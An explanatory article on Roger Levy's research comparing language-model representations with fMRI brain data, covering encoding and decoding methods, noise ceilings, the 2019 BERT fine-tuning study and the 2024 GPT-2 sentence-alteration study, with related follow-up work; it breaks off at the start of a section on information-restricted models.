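# Roger Levy on language models and human brain data

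## How a language model is compared with brain scans

A language model turns each sentence it processes into long lists of numbers. Scanning a person's brain while they read the same sentence produces another long list, with one number for each small patch of brain tissue. Fairly simple statistics can predict part of one list from the other, and newer language models have made those predictions surprisingly good. Nobody built the models to resemble brains, so it is unclear what a model's internal states and brain activity share when they match. It might be the meanings of the words, the grammar that connects them, or just the length of the sentence.

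Roger Levy, a computational psycholinguist who joined MIT in 2016, co-wrote two papers on comparing language models with brain scans. Levy studies how people use knowledge and mental resources to manage uncertainty and understand language, according to the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) retrained a language model while keeping the sentences fixed, and found that it matched the brain scans better when trained on scrambled text. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) altered the sentences instead, using the same model throughout, and traced the match mainly to word meaning in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. Carina Kauf and Greta Tuckute led the second project from conception to first draft. Its contribution statement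 lists Levy as "supporting" on conception and "equal" on supervision, alongside Jacob Andreas and Evelina Fedorenko.

Many papers in this field use "alignment" to mean a statistical match between two sets of measurements, not agreement between an AI's goals and human goals.

### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity by detecting the increase in oxygen-rich blood in active tissue. The scanner gives a separate reading for each voxel, a small cube of tissue (2 millimetres on a side in the processed data used here). fMRI locates activity well, but its timing is poor. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) puts its time resolution at three to six seconds, about as long as it takes to read a sentence. In these experiments, each sentence therefore gives one image that combines the brain's responses to the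 whole sentence, and the changes from word to word are mostly lost.

The brain areas with a special role in language form the language network, a set of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *The Extended Language Network*, an analysis of scans from 772 people, adds 17 areas outside this core system that respond to both written and spoken language. The exact position of the network's regions varies a good deal between people, so averaging many brains together blurs them. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* describes this problem. Researchers therefore find the network separately in each person with a short "localizer" task: the person reads sentences and nonword lists, and the researchers keep the voxels whose responses to the two differ most.

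Kauf and colleagues did this within six broad zones in each half of the brain, keeping the most responsive tenth of the voxels in each zone, or about 1,355 voxels per person in total. Gauthier and Levy used the whole brain, about 200,000 voxels per person, and reduced the data to 256 numbers per sentence while keeping more than 95% of the variance. Any comparison of the two studies' results has to allow for this difference in the tissue examined.

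### The sentences and the readers

The brain images in both studies come from *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018). Volunteers read short passages in the scanner, one sentence at a time. One set has 384 sentences in 96 passages of four, and a separate set has 243 sentences in 72 passages of three or four. Each set covers 24 broad topics, and the topics do not overlap. For example, the 384-sentence set has passages about the clarinet, accordion, piano and violin under musical instruments, while the 243-sentence set covers skiing, dreams, opera and bone fractures. Most of the text sounds like an encyclopedia ("Piranhas have very sharp teeth and are opportunistic carnivores"), but a third of the passages in the 243-sentence set are short narratives.

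Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, with a four-second pause after it. Every volunteer read the whole set three times, in separate sessions. Kauf and colleagues averaged the three readings, which cancels some of the noise.

The weakness of these data is the small number of participants. Eight volunteers read the 384 sentences and six read the 243. Gauthier and Levy used only the 384-sentence set, with its eight readers. Kauf and colleagues used both sets with slightly different exclusion rules, and had ten participants in total, nine for the larger set and six for the smaller.

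### What the model supplies

The language models used here pass a sentence through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for every word, based on the word and its context. The scanner gives one image per sentence, so researchers also need one representation per sentence. How they get it depends on the model.

Gauthier and Levy used BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, and it uses the words both before and after the gap. Gauthier and Levy placed a fixed marker in front of each sentence and took the list of numbers that the final layer computed for that marker. Kauf and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which learned by predicting the next word from the words before it. GPT-2 processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so they took the list for the closing full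 stop, where the model can use the whole sentence. Their main model, the large version called GPT2-xl, has 48 layers, each with 1,600 numbers per word. Both models are now several generations old.

### Encoding, with a worked example

Encoding means predicting brain activity from the model's representation. The basic method is older than these models. Karamolegkou and colleagues recount that in 2008 Tom Mitchell's group predicted brain images for 60 nouns from statistics about which words tend to occur together.

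Kauf and colleagues start by giving GPT2-xl the sentences that the volunteers read and storing its 1,600 numbers for each one. They set a fifth of the sentences aside. With the other four fifths, they take a single voxel and look for the weighted sum of the model's numbers that comes closest to that voxel's readings:

predicted reading = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

The x's are the model's numbers for one sentence. The weights (the w's) and the constant b are the same for all sentences, and the fitting procedure sets them to minimize the sum of the squared errors. To test the fit, the researchers apply the weights, without further adjustment, to the sentences they had set aside and compute the correlation between the predicted and measured readings.

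This invented example shows the arithmetic using two numbers per sentence and one voxel. Sentences A to D are for fitting and E to G are for testing.

| Sentence | Model's numbers | Measured reading | Predicted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fitting) | (0, 0) | 1.2 | 1 |
| B (fitting) | (1, 0) | 2.8 | 3 |
| C (fitting) | (0, 1) | 1.8 | 2 |
| D (fitting) | (1, 1) | 4.2 | 4 |
| E (test) | (0, 2) | 3 | 3 |
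| F (test) | (0, 3) | 5 | 4 |
| G (test) | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |

The best fit to A–D is b = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. This gives predictions of 3, 4 and 5 for the test sentences, where the measured readings are 3, 5 and 4. Both sets average 4, so the predictions deviate from their average by −1, 0 and +1, and the readings by −1, +1 and 0. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the results gives 1. Dividing that by √2 × √2, the sizes of the two sets of deviations, gives a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and readings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the readings, so it would still be 0.5 if they were all twice as high.

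In the real study, Kauf and colleagues repeat this five times, so that every sentence is in the test set once, and average the five correlations for each voxel. They take the median of these averages over each person's voxels, and the median of those values over people is the brain score. They compute this score for each of the 48 layers and report the highest.

Testing on held-out sentences is essential because the regression has far more weights than sentences to fit them to. Even the 384-sentence set leaves only about 307 sentences for fitting 1,600 weights. With that many weights, a regression can reproduce its training data perfectly even when its inputs are random numbers, but it cannot do so for sentences left out of the fitting.

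### Decoding

Decoding works in the opposite direction. Gauthier and Levy predict the model's representation from the brain image. They too fit a linear map on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. To score it, they measure how far the predicted representation is from BERT's actual one, and where the correct sentence ranks when they sort all 384 by closeness to the prediction.

For the toy voxel, sentence B, with the numbers (1, 0), and sentence E, with (0, 2), both have a predicted reading of 3, so no one could tell from that reading alone which of the two the person had read. Decoding therefore has to combine voxels that respond differently, whereas encoding can treat each voxel on its own.

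Encoding and decoding scores also mean different things when the model contains information that the scan doesn't. In encoding, the fit can give a near-zero weight to anything in the model's list that has no counterpart in the voxel. In decoding, every number in the list is a target, so if BERT records some detail of grammar that leaves no trace in the scan, the decoder will get that detail wrong and its score will fall. A model could therefore improve its decoding score by dropping such details.

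Pereira and colleagues originally collected their data for decoding. They trained a decoder on brain images of 180 single concepts, then applied it to images of whole sentences. The target for each sentence was the average of ready-made word vectors (lists of numbers that capture which words appear in similar contexts) for its content words. Given two sentences on different topics and their brain images, the decoder paired them correctly 81% of the time in the 384-sentence set and 85% in the 243-sentence set. For two sentences from the same passage, the figures were 68% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. The scans therefore contain fairly detailed information about content. But the decoder got these results using averaged word vectors, which are the same whatever order the words come in, so good decoding is possible without any grammar in the representation.

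### The noise ceiling and the result of 2021

No model could reach a correlation of 1 on these data. The same person reading the same sentence twice gives two different readings, because the scanner is noisy and attention drifts. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that the data allow. The recipe that Kauf and colleagues follow puts other people's brains in the place of the model: it predicts one reader's voxels from the voxels of the other readers, then extrapolates to what an unlimited number of other readers would give. Using the five people who had read both sets, they got 0.32. (Recipes differ. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), the ceiling comes from predicting one participant's activity from another's.)

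GPT2-xl's raw score on the unaltered sentences was 0.35, slightly above the ceiling, the supposed maximum. This can happen because the ceiling is an estimate from five people of how well other brains predict a brain, which need not be the most that any predictor can achieve. A correlation of 0.35 means that the predictions account for about an eighth of the variation in a typical voxel's readings (0.35 squared is 0.12), so a model can reach the ceiling and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The rest is noise, individual differences, or something that neither the model nor the other readers' brains capture.

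Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, made the ceiling widely known. They compared 43 language models, from plain word vectors to transformers (the family that includes BERT and GPT-2), with three sets of brain recordings, and divided each score by the ceiling. On the Pereira data, GPT2-xl scored close to 100%, while earlier generations of models had typically scored 30 to 50% at most. GPT2-xl did equally well on recordings from electrodes placed on the brain while people read sentences, but scored only 32% on fMRI from people listening to stories.

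Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44 across models), while skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was unrelated to brain scores. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is itself geared to prediction. But in their own tests, GPT2-xl with random weights, before any training, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling over the three data sets, which a simple version of that account does not easily explain. They attributed this result to the transformer's design, whereas Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, have since attributed it to flaws in the test.

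Even if accurate, a ranking of 43 models cannot show what a model and a brain share. The models differ in size, design and training text, and next-word prediction may improve along with whatever drives the score. Isolating the cause requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. Gauthier and Levy had tried this two years before the 2021 study by giving copies of one model different further training. After that study, Kauf, Tuckute and Fedorenko, who had all worked on it, joined Levy and Andreas to test its top-ranked model on the same data, changing the sentences instead of the training.

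## Retraining the model: Gauthier and Levy's 2019 decoding study

Gauthier and Levy reasoned that if a language model matches a brain because both are suited to the same task, training the model for a different task should change how well they match. They fine-tuned (further trained) copies of BERT, an already trained model, on eight different tasks. They then measured how well a decoder could predict each copy's representations from the same brain images.

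Gauthier and Levy planned for two outcomes. If the scans contain every distinction a person needs to understand a sentence, in a form that a linear map can recover, decoding scores would show which task brings a model closest to the brain. If the scans lack some of those distinctions, removing them from the model should not lower the score.

### Eight kinds of further training

Four of the tasks were standard tests of language understanding: deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (paraphrase), answering questions about Wikipedia passages, judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (sentiment). Each task had eight runs of 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, so each run used 8,000 examples. This was light training, but every copy became much better at its task.

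Gauthier and Levy designed the other four tasks themselves, using text from novels that had been part of BERT's original training data. All four are versions of BERT's usual exercise of filling in a blanked-out word:

- In one, they shuffled the words within each sentence. From ", and [blank] so drive can ." the model has to recover "I".
- In another, they shuffled the words within a whole paragraph, so that each input was a random draw of the paragraph's words.
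- In the part-of-speech task, the model only had to name the missing word's grammatical category, out of 49. This removes the pressure to tell one noun from another.
- The control was ordinary word prediction on unshuffled text.

Shuffling destroys word order but leaves some hints about grammar. Gauthier and Levy give the example of a sentence containing "ranch", "rancher" and "dressing". Even when the words are shuffled, "ranch" is more likely than "rancher" to modify "dressing".

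### The regression and its two scores

For each reader and each copy of the model, the decoder is a matrix G that minimizes

J = ‖GB − C‖² + β‖G‖²

B holds the reader's brain images, with 256 numbers per sentence, and C holds the model's representations of the same sentences. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gauthier and Levy divided the 384 sentences into eight groups of 48 and predicted each group with a decoder fitted to the other seven.

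Gauthier and Levy score the decoder in two ways, by mean squared error and by average rank. To rank the piranha sentence, for example, they take the representation the decoder predicted from someone's brain image and sort BERT's actual representations of all 384 sentences by their cosine distance from it. Cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. If four other sentences are closer to the prediction than the piranha sentence is, its rank is 5. The average rank is the mean of these ranks over all the sentences. A perfect decoder scores 1, and guessing scores about 192, the middle of the list.

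With 16 sentences on each topic, a decoder that always identified the right topic but ranked the sentences within it at random would have an average rank of 8.5.

The rank is needed because squared error can fall even when the decoder is no better at telling sentences apart from brain images. If fine-tuning moved every sentence's representation halfway towards the average of them all, the decoder's predictions would move in as well. Each error would be half as large, and the squared error would drop to a quarter. The rank would hardly change, since it depends only on which sentences are nearer than others. An improvement is therefore only convincing if it shows up in both scores.

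### Shuffled text helped and standard tasks hurt

The table shows the results relative to BERT before fine-tuning. The t values measure the average change relative to its variability. Negative values mean less error or a better rank. Gauthier and Levy counted a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.01.

| Further training | Squared error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard tasks together | worse (t ≈ 14.8) | worse (t ≈ 17) |
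| Paraphrase alone | no significant change (t ≈ −2.2) | no significant change (t ≈ 0.79) |
| Words shuffled within paragraphs | better (t ≈ −33.6) | better (t ≈ −26.9) |
| Part-of-speech prediction | better (t ≈ −2.90) | no significant change (t ≈ 2.10) |
| Ordinary word prediction (control) | better (t ≈ −5.68) | no significant change (t ≈ −2.36) |

Retraining on question answering, inference or sentiment made decoding significantly worse, while paragraph shuffling improved it. The paragraph-shuffled model also beat GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors that ignore context, on both scores (t ≈ −23.4 for squared error and −12.1 for rank). Gauthier and Levy describe shuffling within sentences as an improvement too, but give test statistics only for the paragraph version. The models' decoding results diverged within tens of training steps and were mostly stable after about 100.

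The p-values for these t values are as low as 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but they shouldn't be taken at face value. Each data point in the tests is one reader paired with one training run. Four standard tasks with eight runs each and eight readers make 256 data points, but these still come from only eight people. More training runs show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run, not that a ninth reader would show the same effect. If all eight readers changed in the same direction, a simple sign test that counted each reader once would give p ≈ 0.008, just under the threshold.

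In the control condition, further training on ordinary novels also lowered the squared error. The rank fell too, but not significantly. Some of the gain from shuffling may therefore come from the extra training on fiction, but probably not most of it, because the t values for shuffling were much larger.

### How much grammar the shuffled models lost

To find out whether shuffling had really removed syntax, Gauthier and Levy used the structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published in 2019. It relies on diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" both attach to "chased", so "dog" is one link from "chased" and two links from "cat". The probe learns a matrix B that transforms the model's word representations so that, for any two words i and j,

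‖B(wᵢ − wⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The researchers compute these distances between every pair of words in each new sentence, connect the words using the set of links with the shortest total length, and count how many links match the correct diagram.

Both shuffled models got steadily worse on this test during training, but they stayed well above GloVe. In the paper's sample sentence, the probe on GloVe mostly connects identical words or words on the same theme, while a shuffled model gets more of the local attachments right. Gauthier and Levy concluded that shuffling had discarded much of BERT's syntactic information, but not all of it.

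The shuffled models captured less grammar and decoded better, but losing grammar may not have caused the improvement, because shuffling does more than remove word order. A model guessing a missing word from shuffled text has to rely mostly on the topic of the passage, especially when the words are shuffled across a whole paragraph. All four custom tasks also kept the part of BERT's original training in which the model judges whether two sentences are neighbours in a text. When the words are shuffled, shared subject matter is the obvious clue. The shuffled models may have decoded better because their representations carried more about the topic, which the scans record well, rather than because they carried less about syntax. The results of the part-of-speech task, which favours syntax over topic, were too ambiguous to settle the question.

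The standard tasks may have hurt decoding for a related reason. A model can sort film reviews into two kinds without distinguishing piranhas from pianos. Gauthier and Levy also found that different runs of the same standard task produced different patterns of similarity among the 384 sentences, whereas runs of the word-prediction tasks produced closely matching patterns.

### Does the brain discard syntax too?

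Gauthier and Levy declined to conclude that the brain doesn't represent syntax. They offered three other explanations: fMRI may be too slow, a linear map may be too simple, or the volunteers may not have been reading very carefully.

Blaming fMRI is difficult because other researchers had already found traces of syntax with it. Brennan, Stabler and colleagues (2016), in *Abstract linguistic structure correlates with temporal activity during naturalistic comprehension*, analysed scans of 26 people listening to the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*. For each word they computed its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given what came before. Some of their models estimated that probability from the preceding one or two words, and another used a grammar that groups words into phrases. They then calculated the slow blood-oxygen response that each set of surprisals should produce.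 Phrase-based surprisal improved the fit to the recordings in five of the six brain regions they had picked in advance, even after they had accounted for the word-sequence models. The effect was not strong, however, and they found no reliable effect of phrase structure when they searched the whole brain, which is a less sensitive test.

In *Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences*, Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene (2011) had French volunteers read 12-word sequences built from phrases of different sizes, from 12 unrelated words to one 12-word sentence. Activity in several left-hemisphere regions rose with phrase size. A second group of 20 people read versions with invented content words, like "I tosieve that you should begept the tropufal", and activity still rose with phrase size in frontal and posterior temporal regions.

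Later scans also show that brain activity reflects structure, but not as neatly as Pallier and colleagues proposed. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues ran three similar experiments with 74 people. They again found that activity grows with the length of the connected stretch, and in nearly every language region this held even for made-up words. But activity also grew when most of the stretches were not complete phrases (as in "over the floodlit"). And a region that processed only syntax should respond identically to real and made-up words, but no region did.

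These results are compatible with Gauthier and Levy's. Surprisal and phrase size are single numbers that measure how much work a word or phrase takes to process. Brain activity can track that amount without revealing which structure the person has built, because sentences with quite different structures can take the same amount of work. A decoder, by contrast, has to recover the model's whole representation of a sentence. Gauthier and Levy accepted that fMRI may well detect particular syntactic features, and noted that their shuffled models still held some syntactic information.

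The linear map is harder to assess. The scans might contain syntactic information that a weighted sum can't extract, and 384 sentences per reader is little data for fitting anything more flexible. Careless reading is also possible, because the volunteers were told only to read each sentence and think about its meaning, which may have encouraged a shallow impression of the topic. But the *Alice* listeners only had to follow the story, and Shain and colleagues simply asked people to read attentively. If syntactic effects appear in those studies, an undemanding task can't be the whole explanation.

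### Other tasks and a different ranking

Later studies fine-tuned BERT on a wider range of tasks and compared it with scans from the same collection. Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, used encoding, so they predicted the brain from the model. They downloaded ten ready-made fine-tuned models and tested them on the five people who had read both sets of sentences, 627 in total. Four tasks came out ahead:

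- coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing)
- named entities (spotting the names of people, places and companies)
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- shallow syntax (dividing a sentence into its basic phrases)

Plain BERT did worse than at least five of the ten fine-tuned models.

The two studies partly agree on the tasks they share, although fine-tuning now helps and a syntactic task is among the best. Inference, question answering and sentiment, the three that hurt decoding in 2019, gave comparatively large errors in the brain maps that Oota and colleagues show for one reader. The ranking also depends on the recordings. With scans of 82 people listening to a story, the best tasks were paraphrase, summarization and inference. The studies conflict mainly over syntax, since training on it seems to help in Oota and colleagues' study, while training that removes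 it helps in Gauthier and Levy's.

A third study, Sun and Moens's *Fine-tuned vs. Prompt-tuned Supervised Representations* (2023), makes the conflict easier to understand. They returned to decoding, with the same kind of BERT, five people who had read both sets, and nearly the same ten tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every weight in the model, with prompt-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only extra lists of numbers placed in front of the input at each layer. Fine-tuning did not significantly beat prompt-tuning on any task. Coreference and word sense (choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word) decoded best with both methods, and shallow syntax worst.

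Shallow syntax was therefore among the best tasks for encoding and the worst for decoding, on much the same data. Semantic roles followed the same pattern, with one of the three lowest decoding scores after fine-tuning. Coreference did well at both. We would expect this pattern if training on syntax adds details to the model that the scans don't contain, because such details lower only decoding scores. If so, part of the reason Gauthier and Levy found that shuffling helps is that they were decoding.

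How far training moves the model from its starting point probably also matters. In Sun and Moens's work, the three models that decoded worst were those fine-tuned on question answering, shallow syntax and semantic roles, and their representations had zero or negative correlation with plain BERT's. Among the prompt-tuned models, similarity to plain BERT accounted for about 35% of the variance in decoding accuracy in the language network. A task may do badly because learning it overwrites general knowledge that BERT already had, regardless of how the task relates to syntax. But this can't explain the shuffled models, which moved away from plain BERT and improved.

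The studies differ in other ways that could affect the rankings. Gauthier and Levy trained for 250 steps, while Sun and Moens tuned each model for its best performance. Gauthier and Levy used the representation of the marker in front of each sentence, while the later studies averaged the representations of all its words, but Gauthier and Levy got similar results when they tried averaging. The choice of score is less likely to have affected the rankings. Sun and Moens counted how often the decoder matched two sentences to the right two brain images, and Karamolegkou and colleagues show that this kind of score closely tracks the average rank.

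Oota and colleagues class the named-entity task as syntactic, but Sun and Moens class it as a task about the meaning of concepts, so its good scores can support either side. None of the three studies tested the same retrained models with both encoding and decoding. Oota and colleagues suggested using encoding to test whether shuffling still helps.

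## Altering the sentences: word meaning against syntax in Kauf and colleagues' study

The 2019 result is hard to interpret because retraining a model changes many things about it at once. Kauf and colleagues kept the model fixed and altered its input instead. For each voxel in the ten readers' language networks, they fitted the encoding map on the original sentences. They then gave GPT2-xl altered versions of the held-out sentences and used its activations to predict the brain's responses to the originals.

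If the map predicts a voxel as well from a scrambled sentence as from the intact one, its prediction can't depend on anything the scrambling removed. If the prediction gets much worse, it probably depended on what was removed. The readers saw only intact sentences, so the experiment tests which parts of the model's representation produce the match, not how brains respond to scrambled text.

### The beekeeper sentence and its scores

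Kauf and colleagues tried 16 alterations and a control made of random words. The table shows most of these versions of one sentence. Even the "original" is in lower case and has no internal punctuation, so that commas and capitals couldn't affect the comparison.

| Alteration | What GPT2-xl received | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| None | it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen | 0.35 |
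| One swap of neighbouring words | … local plants produce that pollen | 0.32 |
| Reversed order | pollen produce that plants local conserve to interest beekeeper's every in is it | 0.27 |
| Associated words separated by a rule | it beekeeper's conserve plants pollen in to every that is interest local produce | 0.30 |
| Associated words separated by shuffling | in that pollen to is plants every beekeeper's conserve produce interest it local | 0.28 |
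| Content words only | it is beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen | 0.28 |
| Nouns only (including pronouns) | it beekeeper's interest plants pollen | 0.21 |
| Function words only | in every to that | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | conserving regional vegetation that provides pollen is of the utmost importance for beekeepers | 0.31 |
| Sentence from the same passage | beekeepers also discourage the use of pesticides on crops … | 0.31 |
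| Sentence from the same topic | artisanal honey-making emphasizes quality and character over quantity and consistency | 0.11 |
| Random sentence | mosquitos are thin small flying insects that emit a high-pitched sound | 0.01 |
| Random words | of shears metallic is in individual machine for fracture a singer can have | 0.03 |

One swap lowered the score by about 8%. Three, five or seven swaps lowered it by about 17%, and reversing the whole sentence lowered it by 24%. All these drops were statistically significant across the ten readers, so word order does affect the map's score. But after the first few swaps, more swaps made little difference.

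The two "associated words" rows test whether the map depends on words that belong together being close together. Kauf and colleagues measured association by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Reversing a sentence keeps associated words close, so Kauf and colleagues separated them in two other ways. In the first, they put every other content word at the front, the function words in the middle and the remaining content words at the end. In the second, they shuffled each sentence ten times and kept the order with the lowest average PMI. These scrambles reduced the match between model and brain data by 16% and 20%, no more than the milder scrambles did.

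Scrambling sentences affected the model's match to brain data differently from how it affected the human brain's own response. Kauf and colleagues took most of their scrambles from an fMRI study that Mollica and colleagues published in 2020, in which people read the scrambled sentences. The readers' language networks responded as strongly to scrambled sentences as to intact ones, but only when associated words stayed close together.

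Deleting words had much more varied effects. Removing the function words lowered a sentence's score by 20%, about as much as shuffling did. Keeping only the nouns preserved more than half of the score. The same number of random nouns scored only 0.04, so the shortness of the input doesn't explain that result. Function words alone did no better, statistically, than random words.

ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers edited 111 of the 627 by hand. The paraphrases shared, on average, just under half of their words with the originals, yet they scored slightly higher than the reversed sentences, which kept every word. The match therefore doesn't depend on the exact words, though the 11% loss suggests that it is sensitive to small differences in wording or meaning.

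The 0.31 for sentences from the same passage looks equally impressive, but it is misleading. Kauf and colleagues could only exchange sentences within the held-out fifth, to keep the fitting and test sentences separate. A passage has at most four sentences, and the chance that a sentence's three companions all fall outside its fifth is about one half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). As a result, about 54% of the items in this condition were still the original sentences. If those scored 0.35 as usual, the sentences that really changed places must have scored around 0.25. (This treats the overall score as a simple average, which is only roughly right.)

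Kauf and colleagues report that the main pattern held when they repeated the analysis with the sentences split into halves, which left only 17% of the items in place. Another sentence from the same passage is still a much better substitute than a sentence on the same broad topic, where only 9% of the items had stayed in place.

### What goes with a lower score

Kauf and colleagues looked for properties of the altered sentences that might explain the losses. One was how much an alteration changed the model's representation. They correlated the model's representations of the original and altered sentences in each of the 48 layers and 18 conditions, then averaged over sentences. In the last layer, this similarity was 0.95 after one swap, 0.66 for nouns only and 0.39 for random words. Across all layers and conditions, greater similarity was correlated with higher brain scores (r = 0.72).

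The method itself produces some of that correlation. The map is a fixed weighted sum, so an alteration that hardly changes the model's numbers can hardly change the prediction. Cases where the representation changes but the score doesn't are more informative. Heavier scrambling moved the last layer's representation steadily further from the original, while the brain scores stayed roughly level. This suggests that much of what scrambling changes in the model doesn't affect the map's predictions. However, the scores come from the best layer in each condition, which may not be the last.

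The other property was surprisal. Alterations that made the text harder for GPT2-xl to predict also tended to lower the brain score (r = 0.58). This analysis excluded the replacement sentences, because exchanging sentences within a collection doesn't change their average surprisal. That leaves 14 conditions, which is few for a correlation. Deleting the content words makes a string less predictable, distorts its representation and removes its meaning, so we can't tell from either correlation which of these lowers the score.

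### Fitting the map on altered sentences

A map fitted on ordinary sentences may score poorly on scrambled ones simply because their representations are unlike those it was fitted on, even if they still contain everything needed to predict the brain data. Kauf and colleagues therefore also fitted maps on altered sentences and tested them on sentences altered in the same way. These maps can use whatever information survives the alteration, so a low score means that the useful information is gone, or at least that a weighted sum can't recover it.

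They ran both versions with and without the preceding sentences of the passage as input to the model, which made four designs. The pattern of scores over the 18 conditions was similar in all four, with correlations between pairs of designs averaging 0.84 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.96. The lowest correlation involved the design that used altered sentences for fitting and included passage context. That design gave surprisingly high scores even to random words. The size of the scores was less stable across designs, with intact sentences scoring from 0.26 to 0.35.

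The ranking was also much the same when the researchers used two smaller models from the GPT-2 family, averaged the representations over all the words, or used the layer that worked best for intact sentences throughout.

### Does a small loss mean that syntax contributes little?

Kauf and colleagues conclude that the map relies mainly on the meanings of content words and only to a limited extent on syntax. The results support the greater role of content words, since removing them lowered the score by 83%, while no scramble lowered it by more than 24%. But a small loss from scrambling is weaker evidence about syntax than it seems, and Kauf and colleagues discuss several reasons why.

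GPT2-xl may reconstruct the original word order. It has exact access to every word in its input, and most readers could reassemble the beekeeper sentence from its scrambled words. People also repair sentences without being asked to. From "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they usually understand that the daughter got the candle. If the model does something similar, scrambling did not remove the syntax. The drift in the last layer suggests that any repair is incomplete, but a partial repair might be enough for the map.

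The test sentences make such repairs easy. Few statements about beekeeping or piranhas still make sense with the roles reversed, so the words alone are nearly enough to show who does what. Kauf and colleagues expect larger effects from sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only word order shows who met whom, or from pairs that differ in one function word, such as "on the table" and "under the table".

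The measurements may also obscure the effects of syntax, because fMRI is slow and a single list of numbers represents everything the model computed while processing the sentence.

Several of the alterations keep a sentence's words and destroy its structure, but none keeps the structure and replaces the words. The closest is the condition that keeps only function words, but a string like "in every to that" preserves very little grammar. The experiment can therefore show that content words are enough for most of the score, but not how much structure could predict without them.

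### Sentences that differ in who did what

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) created the kind of sentences that Kauf and colleagues' data lacked. For *When word order matters* (revised May 2026), they scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences in six sets of 18. The sentences in a set share most of their words. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes versions that swap the roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Other versions add details or substitute a word.

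Kauf and colleagues compared models and brains without fitting any weights. For each pair of sentences, they computed how similar the two brain images were and how similar the model's two representations were. They then correlated the two lists of similarities, controlling for differences in sentence length. The correlation is higher when sentences with similar brain images also have similar model representations.

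Over all 5,778 pairs, every main type of model correlated positively with the language network, and the differences were small. Most pairs come from different sets, so vocabulary alone can tell them apart. On the 918 pairs from within a set, the results were quite different:

| Type of model | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
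| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 |

The last model uses GPT-4 to label who acts, what they act on, where and when, and then compares two sentences role by role.

The negative values come from the design of the sentence pairs. Pairs with exchanged roles share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, while pairs that differ by a few added details share fewer words and mean nearly the same thing. A model that measures similarity by shared vocabulary therefore ranks the pairs in almost the reverse order. The −0.204 means that the brain's similarities follow more than shared vocabulary and that fMRI is fast enough to detect this, but not that the brain ignores word meaning.

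The transformers' representations of whole sentences were less sensitive to exchanged roles than the brain images were, which fits Kauf and colleagues' finding that models match brains mainly through word content. But that finding does not show that the language network holds little information about structure. If the brain represents who did what to whom and the model's sentence representation mostly does not, the match between them will not reflect that information.

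Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers do encode syntax and roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings on the within-set pairs correlated at 0.84 with human ratings, higher than for any other method they tried. The weakness is in the single list of numbers used to represent a sentence, which was also one of Kauf and colleagues' concerns about their own method.

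However, the brain correlations are very small. Even the highest, 0.070, corresponds to about half a percent of the variance. On the within-set pairs, people's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with the brain similarities, which is odd if the brain similarities reflect meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

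The results also depend heavily on the choice of model and measure. The same graphs did much worse with a different similarity measure, and one of the five transformers had a positive correlation. Models based only on grammatical trees did poorly too, so the evidence favours roles filled by particular words over abstract syntax.

A reviewer also worried that the results might reflect how the sentences looked, because the graph model matched the visual cortex best. Fodor and colleagues reran the analysis controlling for similarities in the visual cortex, and the four types of model stayed in the same order. They had registered their prediction for three of the four in advance, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of analysis.

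### Models trained without words or without grammar

In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) filled the other gap by testing what structure alone predicts. They trained new models on three versions of a large collection of novels: the full text, the content words only, and a version that replaced each word with a code. The code gave the word's part of speech, its grammatical features, such as tense or number, and how many phrases end at that word. A model trained on these codes learns about grammar without seeing the words themselves.

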